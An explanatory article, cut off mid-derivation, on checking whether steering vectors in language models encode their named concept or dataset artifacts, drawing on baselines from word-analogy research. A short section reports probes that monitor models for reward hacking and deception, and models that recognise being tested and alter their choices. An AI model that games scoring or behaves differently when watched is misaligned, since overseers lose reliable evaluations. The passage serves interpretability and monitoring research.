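# Validating that a steering vector encodes the intended concept rather than dataset artifacts

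## What a steering vector is, and how a dataset artifact gets into it

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while the model is running, to change what it writes. Steering vectors are usually named after a concept, such as honesty, refusal or sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). The name comes from the text used to make the vector. Researchers collect some text that shows the concept and some that lacks it, record the model's internal state on both collections, average the states for each, and subtract one average from the other.

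Two collections of text rarely differ in only one respect. The honest answers may also be longer, come from a different website, or begin with "No" more often. Such an unintended difference is an artifact, and the vector encodes it along with the concept, so a vector labeled "honesty" may mostly encode length.

### From activations to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, has 16 layers, and each activation has 2,048 numbers. You can picture an activation as a point in 2,048-dimensional space, and the difference between two activations as an arrow from one point to the other. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two arrows match. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle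 and −1 for opposite directions.

The standard recipe is contrastive activation addition, or CAA. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, started from multiple-choice questions with two options. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang; option A is yes and option B is no. To get a vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, they made two copies of each question, put the letter of the corrigible answer at the end of one copy and the other letter at the end of the other, and recorded the activation at the letter. Subtracting the activation on the negative copy from the activation on the positive copy gives a pair difference. The vector for layer $L$ is the average of the pair differences over the dataset $D$:

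$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\big[a_L(p,c_+)-a_L(p,c_-)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the question, $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the two answer letters, and $a_L$ is the activation at the letter. To steer, they added the vector, times a multiplier $\lambda$, to the activation $h$ at every token after the user's prompt:

$$h' = h + \lambda v_L$$

Adding the corrigibility vector with a multiplier of 1 raised the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 held-out questions. A multiplier of −1 lowered it to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had much less effect on the same kind of test, and adding it slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

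When a dataset has no natural pairs, one can subtract the mean activation of one class from that of the other, as in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026). When every example belongs to a pair, this gives the same vector as averaging the pair differences, because the order of adding and subtracting doesn't matter. Pairing helps because it makes whatever the two halves of a pair share equally common in both classes.

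This difference of means is still the most common way to build a steering vector in language models, according to *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies it to a network that generates particle-physics data. Im and Li (2025) proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that, of all the single fixed vectors one could add to every negative activation, the mean difference brings the negatives closest to their positive partners in average squared distance. The theorem holds for any set of pairs with finite means, so it doesn't show that the vector captures the intended concept. If the positive examples happen to be longer, the best shift from negatives to positives includes a shift in length.

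The same vector can also serve as a probe, a classifier that reads a property from activations without changing them. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The weights often come from logistic regression, as in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), but *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used the difference of means. A common measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

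### What the average adds up

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) assume that each concept has its own direction and that an activation is a weighted sum of those directions. Their example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". The shape and the object are the same in both, so they cancel. The adjective, the colour and the texture change, so the difference between the two activations is the sum of three shifts. If two concepts change together in every pair, the data can't be used to separate their shifts.

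Averaging over a dataset turns this into a statement about frequencies. Suppose that feature $k$, when present, moves the activation by an arrow $f_k$, and that it is present in a share $p_k^+$ of the positive examples and $p_k^-$ of the negatives. Then

$$v = \sum_k \,(p_k^+ - p_k^-)\, f_k$$

A feature that is equally common in both sets cancels out of the steering vector. Every other feature remains, weighted by the difference in its frequency between the two sets, and features represented by longer vectors contribute more. Collecting more examples from the same source reduces random noise but doesn't remove these differences in frequency.

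A feature more common in the negative prompts enters the vector with a minus sign, and there can be many such features. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) examines the prompts used to build a corrigibility vector for Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many smaller components. Of the components active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative ones, so the vector reflects the content of uncorrigible answers as much as that of corrigible ones.

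For example, if the concept's vector has length 1 and a perpendicular vector for a formatting cue, such as a bulleted list, has length 3, their sum points about 72 degrees away from the concept.

| Feature | Length | Share of positives | Share of negatives | Gap | Contribution (gap × length) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 1 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Format cue | 3 | 50% | 20% | 0.3 | 0.9 |

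The examples are decent by ordinary standards, since the gap for the concept is twice the gap for the cue. But the vector has length $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.9^2}\approx 1.08$, so its cosine similarity is $0.6/1.08\approx 0.55$ with the concept and about 0.83 with the format cue. The concept accounts for 31% of the vector's squared length. Scaling the vector up until it adds one full unit of the concept also adds half a unit of the bulleted-list cue.

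Used as a probe on these examples, the pure concept direction has an AUROC of 0.80. The mixed vector has the same AUROC if the two features occur independently within each set, so the score does not reveal the artifact.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested something close to this in a real model by planting the artifact themselves. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, sorted the instructions into five topic groups, and built a skewed dataset in which about 90% of the examples came from one group. They computed each concept's vector by subtracting the average over all the concepts from that concept's average, a variant of plain CAA that is still a difference of means. The resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, and the steering score fell from 0.565 on balanced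 data to 0.306. When they subtracted the topic direction from the vectors, the score rose to 0.583. This recovery is good evidence that the topic caused the drop, but the correction required knowing in advance which artifact to remove.

### The usual artifacts

In multiple-choice data, the answer letter is the obvious artifact to check for. Panickssery and colleagues note that in their format the activations can always be separated by whether they come from an "A" or a "B", whatever the behaviour, and they looked for a second separation by behaviour before trusting a dataset. The usual remedy is to randomise which letter marks the positive answer, so that the letter's effect cancels in the average.

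In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) balanced which letter, or which of "Yes" and "No", stood for the positive answer in 40 datasets. They then measured, for each question, how steeply the model's preference for the positive answer rose with the steering multiplier. In many datasets the slope still depended heavily on which letter or word stood for the positive answer, and in several of them steering lowered the preference for the positive answer on nearly half the questions. The additive account can't explain this on its own, because in that account a balanced letter contributes nothing. Balancing removes the letter from the average, but the model may still respond to the vector differently depending on which letter stands for the positive answer.

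Differences in length are easy to overlook because people seldom check token counts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) kept discarding the longest and shortest responses until both classes had the same mean length. The classes can also differ in template (the fixed wording around the part that varies), register (formal or chatty, hedged or blunt) and topic. A difference in topic can bring other differences with it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, in which an age direction derived from text prompts mostly about old men also changes gender.

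The broadest artifact is the source dataset. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, built one vector by contrasting PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, with Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They wanted the general instructions to cancel out ordinary assistant behaviour, but anything else that distinguishes the two collections also survives the subtraction. Their other vector contrasted unsafe with safe responses. When they broke it into parts, some parts related to refusing requests, and removing those changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Refusal is a neighbouring concept rather than a formatting accident, and a researcher reading the examples could easily miss it.

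### Five claims under one name

When someone says that a vector "encodes" a concept, they may mean any of the following:

1. The vector separates the positive examples from the negative ones.
2. It transfers: it also succeeds on data from a different source, subject or format.
3. It changes behaviour: adding it alters what the model writes.
4. The change is specific to it: a comparable vector that lacks the concept doesn't have the same effect, and the real one doesn't disturb behaviour that has nothing to do with the concept.
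5. The model itself uses this direction for the concept, when nobody is steering.

If a steering vector separates the examples used to build it, that is almost no evidence that it encodes the intended concept. With many dimensions and few examples, a difference of means can separate almost any labelling of its own data. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that would predict whether a model was about to abandon a correct answer when the user pushed back. Their pilot had 52 episodes from 13 questions, and each activation had 1,536 numbers. The AUROC was 0.81 on those episodes, but it fell to 0.53 when they scored each question with a vector made from the others. The same procedure found a direction for whether the prompt contained any pushback, with an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out questions, so the method could find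 a direction where one existed.

Held-out examples reveal overfitting but not artifacts, because they come from the same source and contain the same artifacts. In the toy case, the mixed vector would again have an AUROC of 0.80 on new examples with the same frequencies. If the format cue were present in half of each set, the mixed vector's AUROC would drop to 0.65, while the pure concept direction's would stay at 0.80. This is why it is useful to test transfer between subject areas, though the test only exposes artifacts that the new data doesn't share.

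How well a vector separates positive from negative activations is related to how well it steers, but neither guarantees the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors steer more reliably when the positive and negative activations are further apart. But Aamir and Bin Adil cite work in which probes could detect sycophancy in several parts of a model, while steering with the probe directions from the model's main activations worked poorly.

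A steering vector can change a model's behaviour substantially without encoding the intended concept. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a small Llama model that had to say whether one statement followed from another or contradicted it. The model answered "entailment" every time, so it got every contradiction wrong. They built a vector from the difference between its successes and its failures, and adding it on the contradiction questions raised accuracy there to 100%. But adding it on the questions the model already handled reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now called valid inferences contradictions. The model had succeeded only where "entailment" was the right answer, so the difference between successes and failures was also a difference between labels, and the vector mostly changed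 which label the model gave. Testing only on the contradiction questions would not have revealed this. Comparisons with random or shuffled vectors check the other half of specificity, which is whether a quite different vector would have worked as well.

Even if adding a vector has a specific effect, the model may not normally use that direction. Adding the vector can produce activations that would never occur otherwise, and the model's behaviour on them is weak evidence about how it normally represents anything. A test of normal use has to start from the model's own activations, for example by removing the direction from them and checking whether the behaviour goes away.

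### Why safety work depends on the difference

These distinctions matter more as developers rely less on what models write. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers worry that a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of its thinking, which makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that watch for reward hacking, where a model games the scoring of a task. A monitor for reward hacking or deception needs separation that transfers, but it doesn't have to change behaviour. If it partly relies on a format cue, it may miss a lie in a format that its makers never tried.

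Steering tests of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, require a vector specific to that concept. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's internal readouts linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. One response is to suppress the awareness and see whether the model behaves worse. According to Hua, Anthropic did this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly with vectors from pairs of prompts that called a scenario fictional or real. Fiction and testing are overlapping but distinct concepts, so if the model's behavior changes under such a vector, the conclusion depends on whether the vector changed the model's representation of fiction or of testing.

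Steering vectors have also reached deployed products. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic listed them in 2026 among the methods it would use to limit Claude Fable 5's help with frontier AI development without telling the user, then withdrew the plan within 48 hours. A developer who uses steering this way may not care whether the model itself uses the direction, but side effects matter a great deal because any artifact in the vector affects every steered response.

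## What the word-analogy test measured once its baselines were run

In the 2010s, well before anyone steered a language model by subtracting vectors, researchers used subtraction to isolate concepts in word vectors. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word wherever it occurs, and training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to "queen". The paper explained this by proposing that all pairs of words in the same relation differ by roughly the same vector, which it called an offset. Steering vectors rely on much the same assumption. For word vectors, the main evidence for it was a test in which high scores depended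 partly on something other than the offset.

### How the test worked

Each question supplies three words, $a$, $a^*$ and $b$, and the right answer is the word $b^*$ that stands to $b$ as $a^*$ stands to $a$. With "man", "woman" and "king", the right answer is "queen". The program adds the offset to the start word $b$ and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result:

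$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_x \cos(x,\; b + a^* - a)$$

Mikolov and colleagues answered 39.6% of 8,000 grammatical questions correctly with the best vectors they tried. They pointed out that guessing would get a small fraction of a percent right, which makes the result look remarkable.

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced a larger set of 19,544 questions in 14 categories, including capitals, currencies and plurals, which became the standard benchmark and is usually called the Google test set. The paper also reported that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. CAA averages pair differences in the same way.

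The same paper mentions, in parentheses, that the search discards the three words in the question. So a program that receives "man", "woman" and "king" can't answer "king", even if "king" is the closest word to the result.

### Linzen's baselines

In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) checked how much of the score depended on the offset. He ran the Google questions through several functions, most of which leave out part of the arithmetic or change its direction.

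| Function | Word it returns | Input words excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| VANILLA | nearest to $b + a^* - a$ | no |
| ADD | nearest to $b + a^* - a$ | yes |
| ONLY-B | nearest to $b$ | yes |
| IGNORE-A | nearest to $b + a^*$ | yes |
| ADD-OPPOSITE | nearest to $b - (a^* - a)$ | yes |
| REVERSE (ADD) | nearest to $b^* + a - a^*$, where $b$ is now the right answer | yes |

ADD is the usual method, and VANILLA applies the formula literally. VANILLA hardly ever worked, because the nearest word was the start word $b$ in 93% of the questions and $a^*$ in another 5%. In king − man + woman, $b$ is "king" and $a^*$ is "woman".

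With the input words excluded, ADD averaged .60 on one of Linzen's three sets of word vectors. ONLY-B, which doesn't use the offset, scored only .36 lower, so it must have averaged about .24. IGNORE-A, which uses $a^*$ but doesn't subtract $a$, scored within .29 of ADD.

Scores differed widely between categories, which the averages don't show. On plurals, ONLY-B scored .70, and ADD-OPPOSITE scored .45 even though it moves away from the plural. The plural of a noun is often the nearest word to its singular, so a program that starts at "banana" and isn't allowed to return "banana" has a good chance of returning "bananas" whatever it adds. The baselines did poorly on superlatives such as "bad" and "worst", so ADD's correct answers there are much better evidence for an offset.

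The baselines can also change which vectors look best. Linzen's three sets of vectors differed only in how many neighbouring words counted as context during training. The set with the narrowest context had the lowest accuracy on ADD, .53, but the largest margin over ONLY-B, .42. Ranking by accuracy alone would put this set last, although it had the strongest evidence of consistent offsets.

Linzen also reversed the questions, for example going from "Illinois" to "Chicago" instead of from "Chicago" to "Illinois". If every city differs from its state by the same vector, subtracting that vector should work as reliably as adding it. But ADD's accuracy on US cities fell from .69 to .17. This category is a somewhat unfair example, because a state has many cities and the test accepts only one. Accuracy also fell on common capitals, though, from .90 to .53, and each country has only one capital.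 Across categories, the change in ADD's accuracy after reversal had a correlation of .72 with the change in ONLY-B's, so a baseline that uses no offset predicted fairly well where the offset method would do worse.

### Why the start word wins

Some simple algebra helps to explain the 93%. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that when all the vectors have length 1, as they usually do in this test, searching for the word nearest to $b + a^* - a$ is the same as searching for the word $x$ with the highest value of

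$$\cos(x,b) + \cos(x,a^*) - \cos(x,a)$$

The answer should therefore be similar to $b$ and $a^*$ and unlike $a$. The start word has a big advantage here, because its similarity to itself is 1. If you subtract the start word's total from the right answer's, you find that the right answer wins only if

$$(b^*-b)\cdot(a^*-a) \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert b^*-b\rVert^2$$

When the two offsets are equally long, this means the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. VANILLA's failure is therefore strong evidence against a nearly constant offset, but not against the weaker claim that the offsets partly share a direction. Two offsets 70 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.34. In a 300-dimensional space, the cosine similarity between unrelated directions is typically within about 0.06 of zero, so 0.34 would be a real regularity, and VANILLA would still return the start word.

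The usual defence of excluding the input words is that a person would rule them out too, since anyone who understands the question "man is to woman as king is to what?" knows the answer isn't "king". Linzen accepts this, but replies that once the rule is built into the program, the program's success is no longer good evidence about how the vectors are arranged. The exclusions are fine for answering analogy questions, but showing that a relation is a direction in the space requires a baseline with the same exclusions, and ONLY-B is the obvious one.

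The first term in Levy and Goldberg's sum, similarity to the start word, can outweigh the other two. When given the analogy "London is to England as Baghdad is to ...", the program returned "Mosul", another Iraqi city, instead of "Iraq". Mosul had a similarity of 0.755 to Baghdad, compared with 0.631 for Iraq, and neither word had a similarity above 0.16 to London or England.

Levy and Goldberg also tried scoring by direction alone, choosing the word $b^*$ for which the direction of $b^*-b$ was closest to that of $a^*-a$, however far it was from $b$. Accuracy on the Google set fell from 62.70% to 14.51%. Their explanation is that many feminine words lie in the right direction from "king" without being royal, so the search must also take closeness to "king" into account. Scoring by direction did better than the usual method (44.77% against 38.49%) on another dataset, SemEval, where the task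 was to rank word pairs that were already related. So the offsets did contain information about the relation, but finding the right word in a whole vocabulary also required closeness.

### What later checks added

*The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) repeated the test on a harder set of 98,000 questions covering 40 relations. Without exclusions, the start word was again the most likely answer, and the right word was as rare as any other. With exclusions, accuracy fell steadily as the right answer got further from the start word. The exclusions also sometimes ruled out the right answer. For example, a program that can't repeat an input word can't correctly complete "snow is to white as sugar is to ___", because the answer is "white".

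A low score is also ambiguous, because the vectors can encode a relation that adding a single offset doesn't retrieve. Rogers and colleagues cite earlier work in which a supervised method recovered some relations that the offset method had missed.

Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, ran the Google questions on three sizes of GloVe, a widely used set of ready-made word vectors.

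| Numbers per vector | Score with input words excluded | Score with input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46.24% | 30.43% |
| 100 | 63.19% | 33.47% |
| 300 | 71.85% | 19.42% |

Of the three sets of vectors, the largest did best with the exclusions and worst without them. When the program returned an input word, that word was the start word, the right answer's partner, 99% of the time. Schluter concludes that the two words in a pair are often so close together that their difference nearly vanishes, and Rogers and colleagues also think the offset is usually too small to matter. But small size can't be the whole explanation. If the right answer is equally close to the start word, a small offset that points the right way is enough to reach it, because the inequality above depends on the angle between the offsets and on their relative lengths.

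Schluter also warns against the plots that often accompany these results, in which lines between paired words look parallel. Such plots usually come from principal component analysis, which projects the vectors onto the two directions in which they vary most. If someone plots only countries and capitals, and each group forms a cluster, the lines between the clusters will look roughly parallel even if the pairs have no consistent offset. Plots of activations on positive and negative examples can mislead in the same way.

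The exclusion rule was still used after these criticisms. *Sentence Analogies* (Zhu and de Melo, 2020) extended the test from words to whole sentences and included the rule in its formula.

### "Doctor", "nurse" and the missing answer

The exclusions had their most public effect on claims about gender bias. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) took its title from such an analogy, and its questionnaire for human raters included "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example of a stereotype.

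In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) reran such queries but allowed the input words as answers. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "doctor", and the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". The standard method's code could not return input words, so, as Nissim and colleagues argue, it isn't fair to call word vectors biased for failing to return "doctor".

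But the new answers aren't evidence that the vectors are unbiased. With the input words allowed, accuracy on the Google set fell from .74 to .21, mostly because the program kept returning the start word. It would probably have returned "doctor" whether or not the vectors were biased. Linzen's baselines would be more informative. If "nurse" is the nearest word to "doctor", or if it also comes up when you go from "she" to "he", the gender offset didn't produce it. If it comes up only when you go from "he" to "she", the stereotype is a better explanation.

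Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases, which other methods have found, but they object to measuring those biases with analogies, partly because the results depend so much on the researcher's choices. The 2016 paper uses its own search formula, which limits how far apart two paired words may be, and a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words. With those settings, "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" gives "midwife". Tightening the distance limit slightly changes the answer to "nurse", and tightening it further changes it to "doctors". Doubling the vocabulary gives "gynecologist", which had been just too rare to include.

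They also found that Manzini and colleagues had accidentally run their queries backwards in a 2019 paper on racial bias, yet had still picked answers from the top results that seemed to confirm the stereotypes. Someone reading through steered outputs for signs of the intended concept could easily find false confirmation in the same way.

### Analogy arithmetic in language models

Vector arithmetic has recently reappeared in research on the internal activations of language models. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick studied models with between 124 million and 176 billion parameters. They found that in some tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense, one of the model's own components adds a vector as a key step. Because the model does the adding, this evidence, unlike the 2013 test, bears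 on whether a model itself uses a direction. No nearest-word score can establish that. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a theory of how training could produce such arithmetic, in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, ran the original word-analogy test on Llama-2-7b. They put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and recorded the activation at the word's last token. Arithmetic on these raw activations was 47% accurate on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing.

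They suspected that other information about the words, such as their spelling, was getting in the way. To filter it out they used attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one token position to another. Earlier work had identified some heads that copy a word's meaning and others that copy its literal tokens. Each head $h$ has two matrices, $V_h$ and $O_h$, whose product determines what it extracts from an activation. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 heads that were best at copying meaning:

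$$L = \sum_{h} O_h V_h$$

Feucht and colleagues multiplied every activation by $L$, which they call a concept lens, and did the arithmetic on the results. Accuracy rose to 80%. A similar token lens, made from the heads that copy literal tokens, worked better on analogies that depend on spelling. For analogies such as "code" is to "coding" as "dance" is to "dancing", they report about 80% accuracy on the project's website, against about 30% for raw activations.

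The scoring differs from the 2013 test in two ways. One makes the test stricter and the other makes it more lenient. It is stricter because input words were evidently allowed as answers, since the paper describes no exclusion of them and reports that the wrong answers were often input words. ONLY-B would score zero under this rule because the nearest word to "China" is "China", so the 80% can't come from closeness to the start word alone.

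But the answer only has to be the nearest among the words in the same task, which *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026) describes for capital cities as all the countries and capitals. The Google set's common-capitals category has 506 questions made from 23 pairs, so there are 46 candidates. Levy and Goldberg's program chose from 189,533 words. With only 46 candidates, an offset that moved any country towards capitals in general might be enough, as long as each country was already closest to its own capital. Offsets from mismatched pairs would help to test that.

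The paper's comparisons rule out some simpler explanations. Feucht and colleagues also tried summing the matrices of all the attention heads, and the more selective lenses beat this sum on most tasks, so the improvement doesn't come from just any transformation built from the model's weights. The concept lens helped most with capitals and family words, and the token lens with most spelling changes. A scoring flaw that affected every task equally would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The pattern also fits the view of Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, that grammatical analogies involve little reasoning about relations. Given that "try" becomes "trying", anyone can turn the made-up verb "zoop" into "zooping" without knowing what it means.

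Feucht and colleagues expected one category, opposites, to fail. "Possible" and "impossible" are opposites of each other, so a single offset that turned each word into the other would have to equal its own negative, and only the zero vector does. A poor score on this category means that the relation isn't an offset, but the model may still represent opposites in another way.

### The same checks on a steering vector

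Some steering tests also exclude possible answers, much as the analogy test excludes certain words. Suppose a researcher measures steering by comparing only the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". The steered model might now be more likely to refuse or write nonsense than to answer, and the score wouldn't show it. To catch this, the researcher can report how much probability goes to neither letter, or let the model write freely and count "no change" and "incoherent" among the possible results.

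In steering, ONLY-B corresponds to the model without the vector. Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility vector, for example, gets credit only for the 0.26 it added to the unsteered model's average probability of the corrigible answer. A random vector of the same length is a harder baseline to beat, since adding almost any large vector changes what a model writes.

A less obvious counterpart to IGNORE-A is to steer with the average activation on the positive examples, without subtracting the negatives. If that works equally well, the contrast between the two sets contributed little, and there is not much reason to name the vector after that contrast.

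Linzen's two changes of direction also apply to steering vectors. The equivalent of ADD-OPPOSITE is to subtract the vector and see whether the intended behaviour still increases. If it does, the model is probably reacting to the perturbation regardless of its direction. The corrigibility vector passes this check, since subtracting it made the corrigible answer less likely. The equivalent of REVERSE is to start from cases where the model already shows the concept, subtract the vector and see whether the concept goes away. Some asymmetry is likely, for the same reason as with US cities. There are many ways to be dishonest, so an honesty vector could work in both directions and still score badly in reverse if the test detects only one kind of lie.

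These checks all test whether the vector causes the result, and a vector that mostly encodes an artifact can pass them. An "honesty" vector that mostly made answers shorter could have a large, reversible effect on the honesty score if the judge gave short answers higher scores.

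## Parallel differences and the shuffled-pair test

Before averaging pair differences into a steering vector, a researcher can check whether they point the same way. Hundreds of differences in a space with thousands of dimensions won't align by accident, but their agreement may reflect only the distance between two groups of points rather than a concept. Differences between groups that are far enough apart align however the points are paired. A simple test from word-vector research is to shuffle the pairs and measure how much agreement remains.

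### Three terms in the analogy score

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, began by splitting the analogy score into parts. Write $o_a = a^*-a$ for the offset of the example pair and $o_b = b^*-b$ for the offset of the pair that the program has to complete. Leaving aside a division by the vectors' lengths, the similarity between the predicted point $b+o_a$ and the right answer $b^*$ is

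$$(b+o_a)\cdot b^* \;=\; b\cdot b^* + o_a\cdot b^* \;=\; b\cdot b^* + o_a\cdot o_b + o_a\cdot b$$

The last step replaces $b^*$ with $b+o_b$. The first term, $b\cdot b^*$, is the within-pair similarity, for example how close "Paris" is to "France". Linzen's ONLY-B baseline ranks words by this term alone. The second term, $o_a\cdot o_b$, is the similarity between the two offsets, which is what the test was supposed to measure. The third term, $o_a\cdot b$, compares the first pair's offset with the start word and is the same for every candidate answer, so it doesn't affect which word is chosen.

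Fournier and colleagues computed the three terms for a standard set of word2vec vectors on BATS, a collection of 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Within-pair similarity was the largest term. Offset similarity was smaller in almost every relation, though always positive. The offsets themselves were about as long as the word vectors, so the second term is weak because the offsets point in different directions, and not because they are short, as Schluter had suggested. (Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are exactly 1 apart, so even fairly similar words can have a long offset.)

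This explains why the analogy test measures offsets poorly, but it doesn't show whether the offsets encode anything. To find out, we need to know how similar two offsets would be without the relation, and that similarity isn't zero.

### Concentration and pairing consistency

Fournier and colleagues proposed two scores. The offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine similarity between the offsets of a relation. If $\hat{o}_i$ is the offset of pair $i$, scaled to length 1, then for $N$ pairs

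$$\text{OCS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\hat{o}_i\cdot\hat{o}_j$$

It is 1 if all the offsets are parallel and about 0 if their directions are unrelated.

The pairing consistency score (PCS) compares true word pairs with shuffled ones. Each shuffle keeps the start words in place and reorders the end words so that no true pair remains. For example, "France" might go with "Beijing" and "China" with "Ottawa". Fournier and colleagues made 50 shuffles for each relation. For each shuffle, they computed the similarities among the true offsets and among the shuffled offsets, then the AUROC for telling the two sets of similarities apart. The PCS is the average AUROC over the 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means that true offsets are no more parallel than shuffled ones.

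They also built artificial relations that by construction have no consistent pairing. Some shuffled the pairs within a relation. Others took start words from one relation and end words from another, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs, or replaced one side with random words. These are the concentration scores for the word2vec vectors, with the pairing consistency of the real pairs in the last row:

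| Word pairs | Inflection (plurals, verb endings) | Derivation (prefixes, suffixes) | Encyclopedic (capitals, animal sounds) | Lexicographic (synonyms, antonyms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | .295 | .156 | .198 | .031 |
| Shuffled within the relation | .111 | .088 | .170 | .015 |
| Mismatched relations of the same type | .147 | .120 | .260 | .093 |
| Mismatched relations of different types | .175 | .173 | .223 | .134 |
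| Random start words | .090 | .075 | .204 | .069 |
| Random end words | .063 | .060 | .137 | .059 |
| **Pairing consistency, real pairs** | **.851** | **.679** | **.559** | **.539** |

The artificial relations all had a pairing consistency of about .5, as expected. When both words in each pair were random, the concentration was .000, so parallel offsets don't arise from random words. However, offsets can easily be parallel when the paired words don't share a relation. Shuffling the encyclopedic pairs lowered their concentration only from .198 to .170, and pairs from mismatched encyclopedic relations reached .260, higher than the real pairs. Inflection was the only type in which the real pairs had the highest concentration.

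### Why two clusters are enough

Suppose the start words form a cluster with centre $m_s$ and the end words form another with centre $m_e$. Each word is its cluster's centre plus a deviation, so the offset of pair $i$ is

$$o_i = (m_e - m_s) + (e_i - s_i)$$

where $s_i$ and $e_i$ are the deviations of the start and end words. The first bracket is the same for every pair and doesn't depend on the pairing. If the deviations are unrelated, the average cosine similarity between two offsets is roughly

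$$\frac{D^2}{D^2+\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $D$ is the distance between the centres and each $\sigma^2$ is a cluster's average squared deviation. A concentration of .260 requires $D^2$ to be only about a third of the combined scatter, so the clusters don't have to be far apart. One tight cluster can be enough, because its centre will usually differ from the average of a random set of words. Mismatched relations probably score so high because their clusters are further apart, as Fournier and colleagues suggest.

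Pairing affects only the second bracket. If "Paris" deviates from the average capital as "France" deviates from the average country, the deviations mostly cancel and the true offset is close to $m_e-m_s$, but after shuffling they no longer cancel. A PCS above .5 is therefore evidence that moving along the common direction takes "France" towards "Paris" in particular, not just towards capitals.

By this measure, some of the regularities are real. For inflection, two true offsets are more similar than two shuffled ones 85% of the time. For encyclopedic relations, this falls to 56%, which is above chance but far below what the famous examples suggest. Fournier and colleagues tested six sets of word vectors, and all six had an average pairing consistency above .5 for every type of relation, although the lowest was only .508.

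Pairing consistency also ranks some vectors and relations differently than the usual analogy test does. Numberbatch, a set of word vectors that draws on a database of common-sense knowledge, scored .360 on inflection in the usual test, far behind word2vec's .686, but its pairing consistency was higher (.924 against .851). Word2vec scored slightly better on encyclopedic relations than on derivation in the usual test (.198 against .158), but its pairing consistency was clearly better on derivation.

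### Re-pairing leaves a steering vector unchanged

The same algebra applies to activations, with the negative examples as start words and the positive examples as end words. Let $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ be the activations on the two halves of pair $i$, and let $\pi$ be any reshuffling of the negatives. The average of the re-paired differences is

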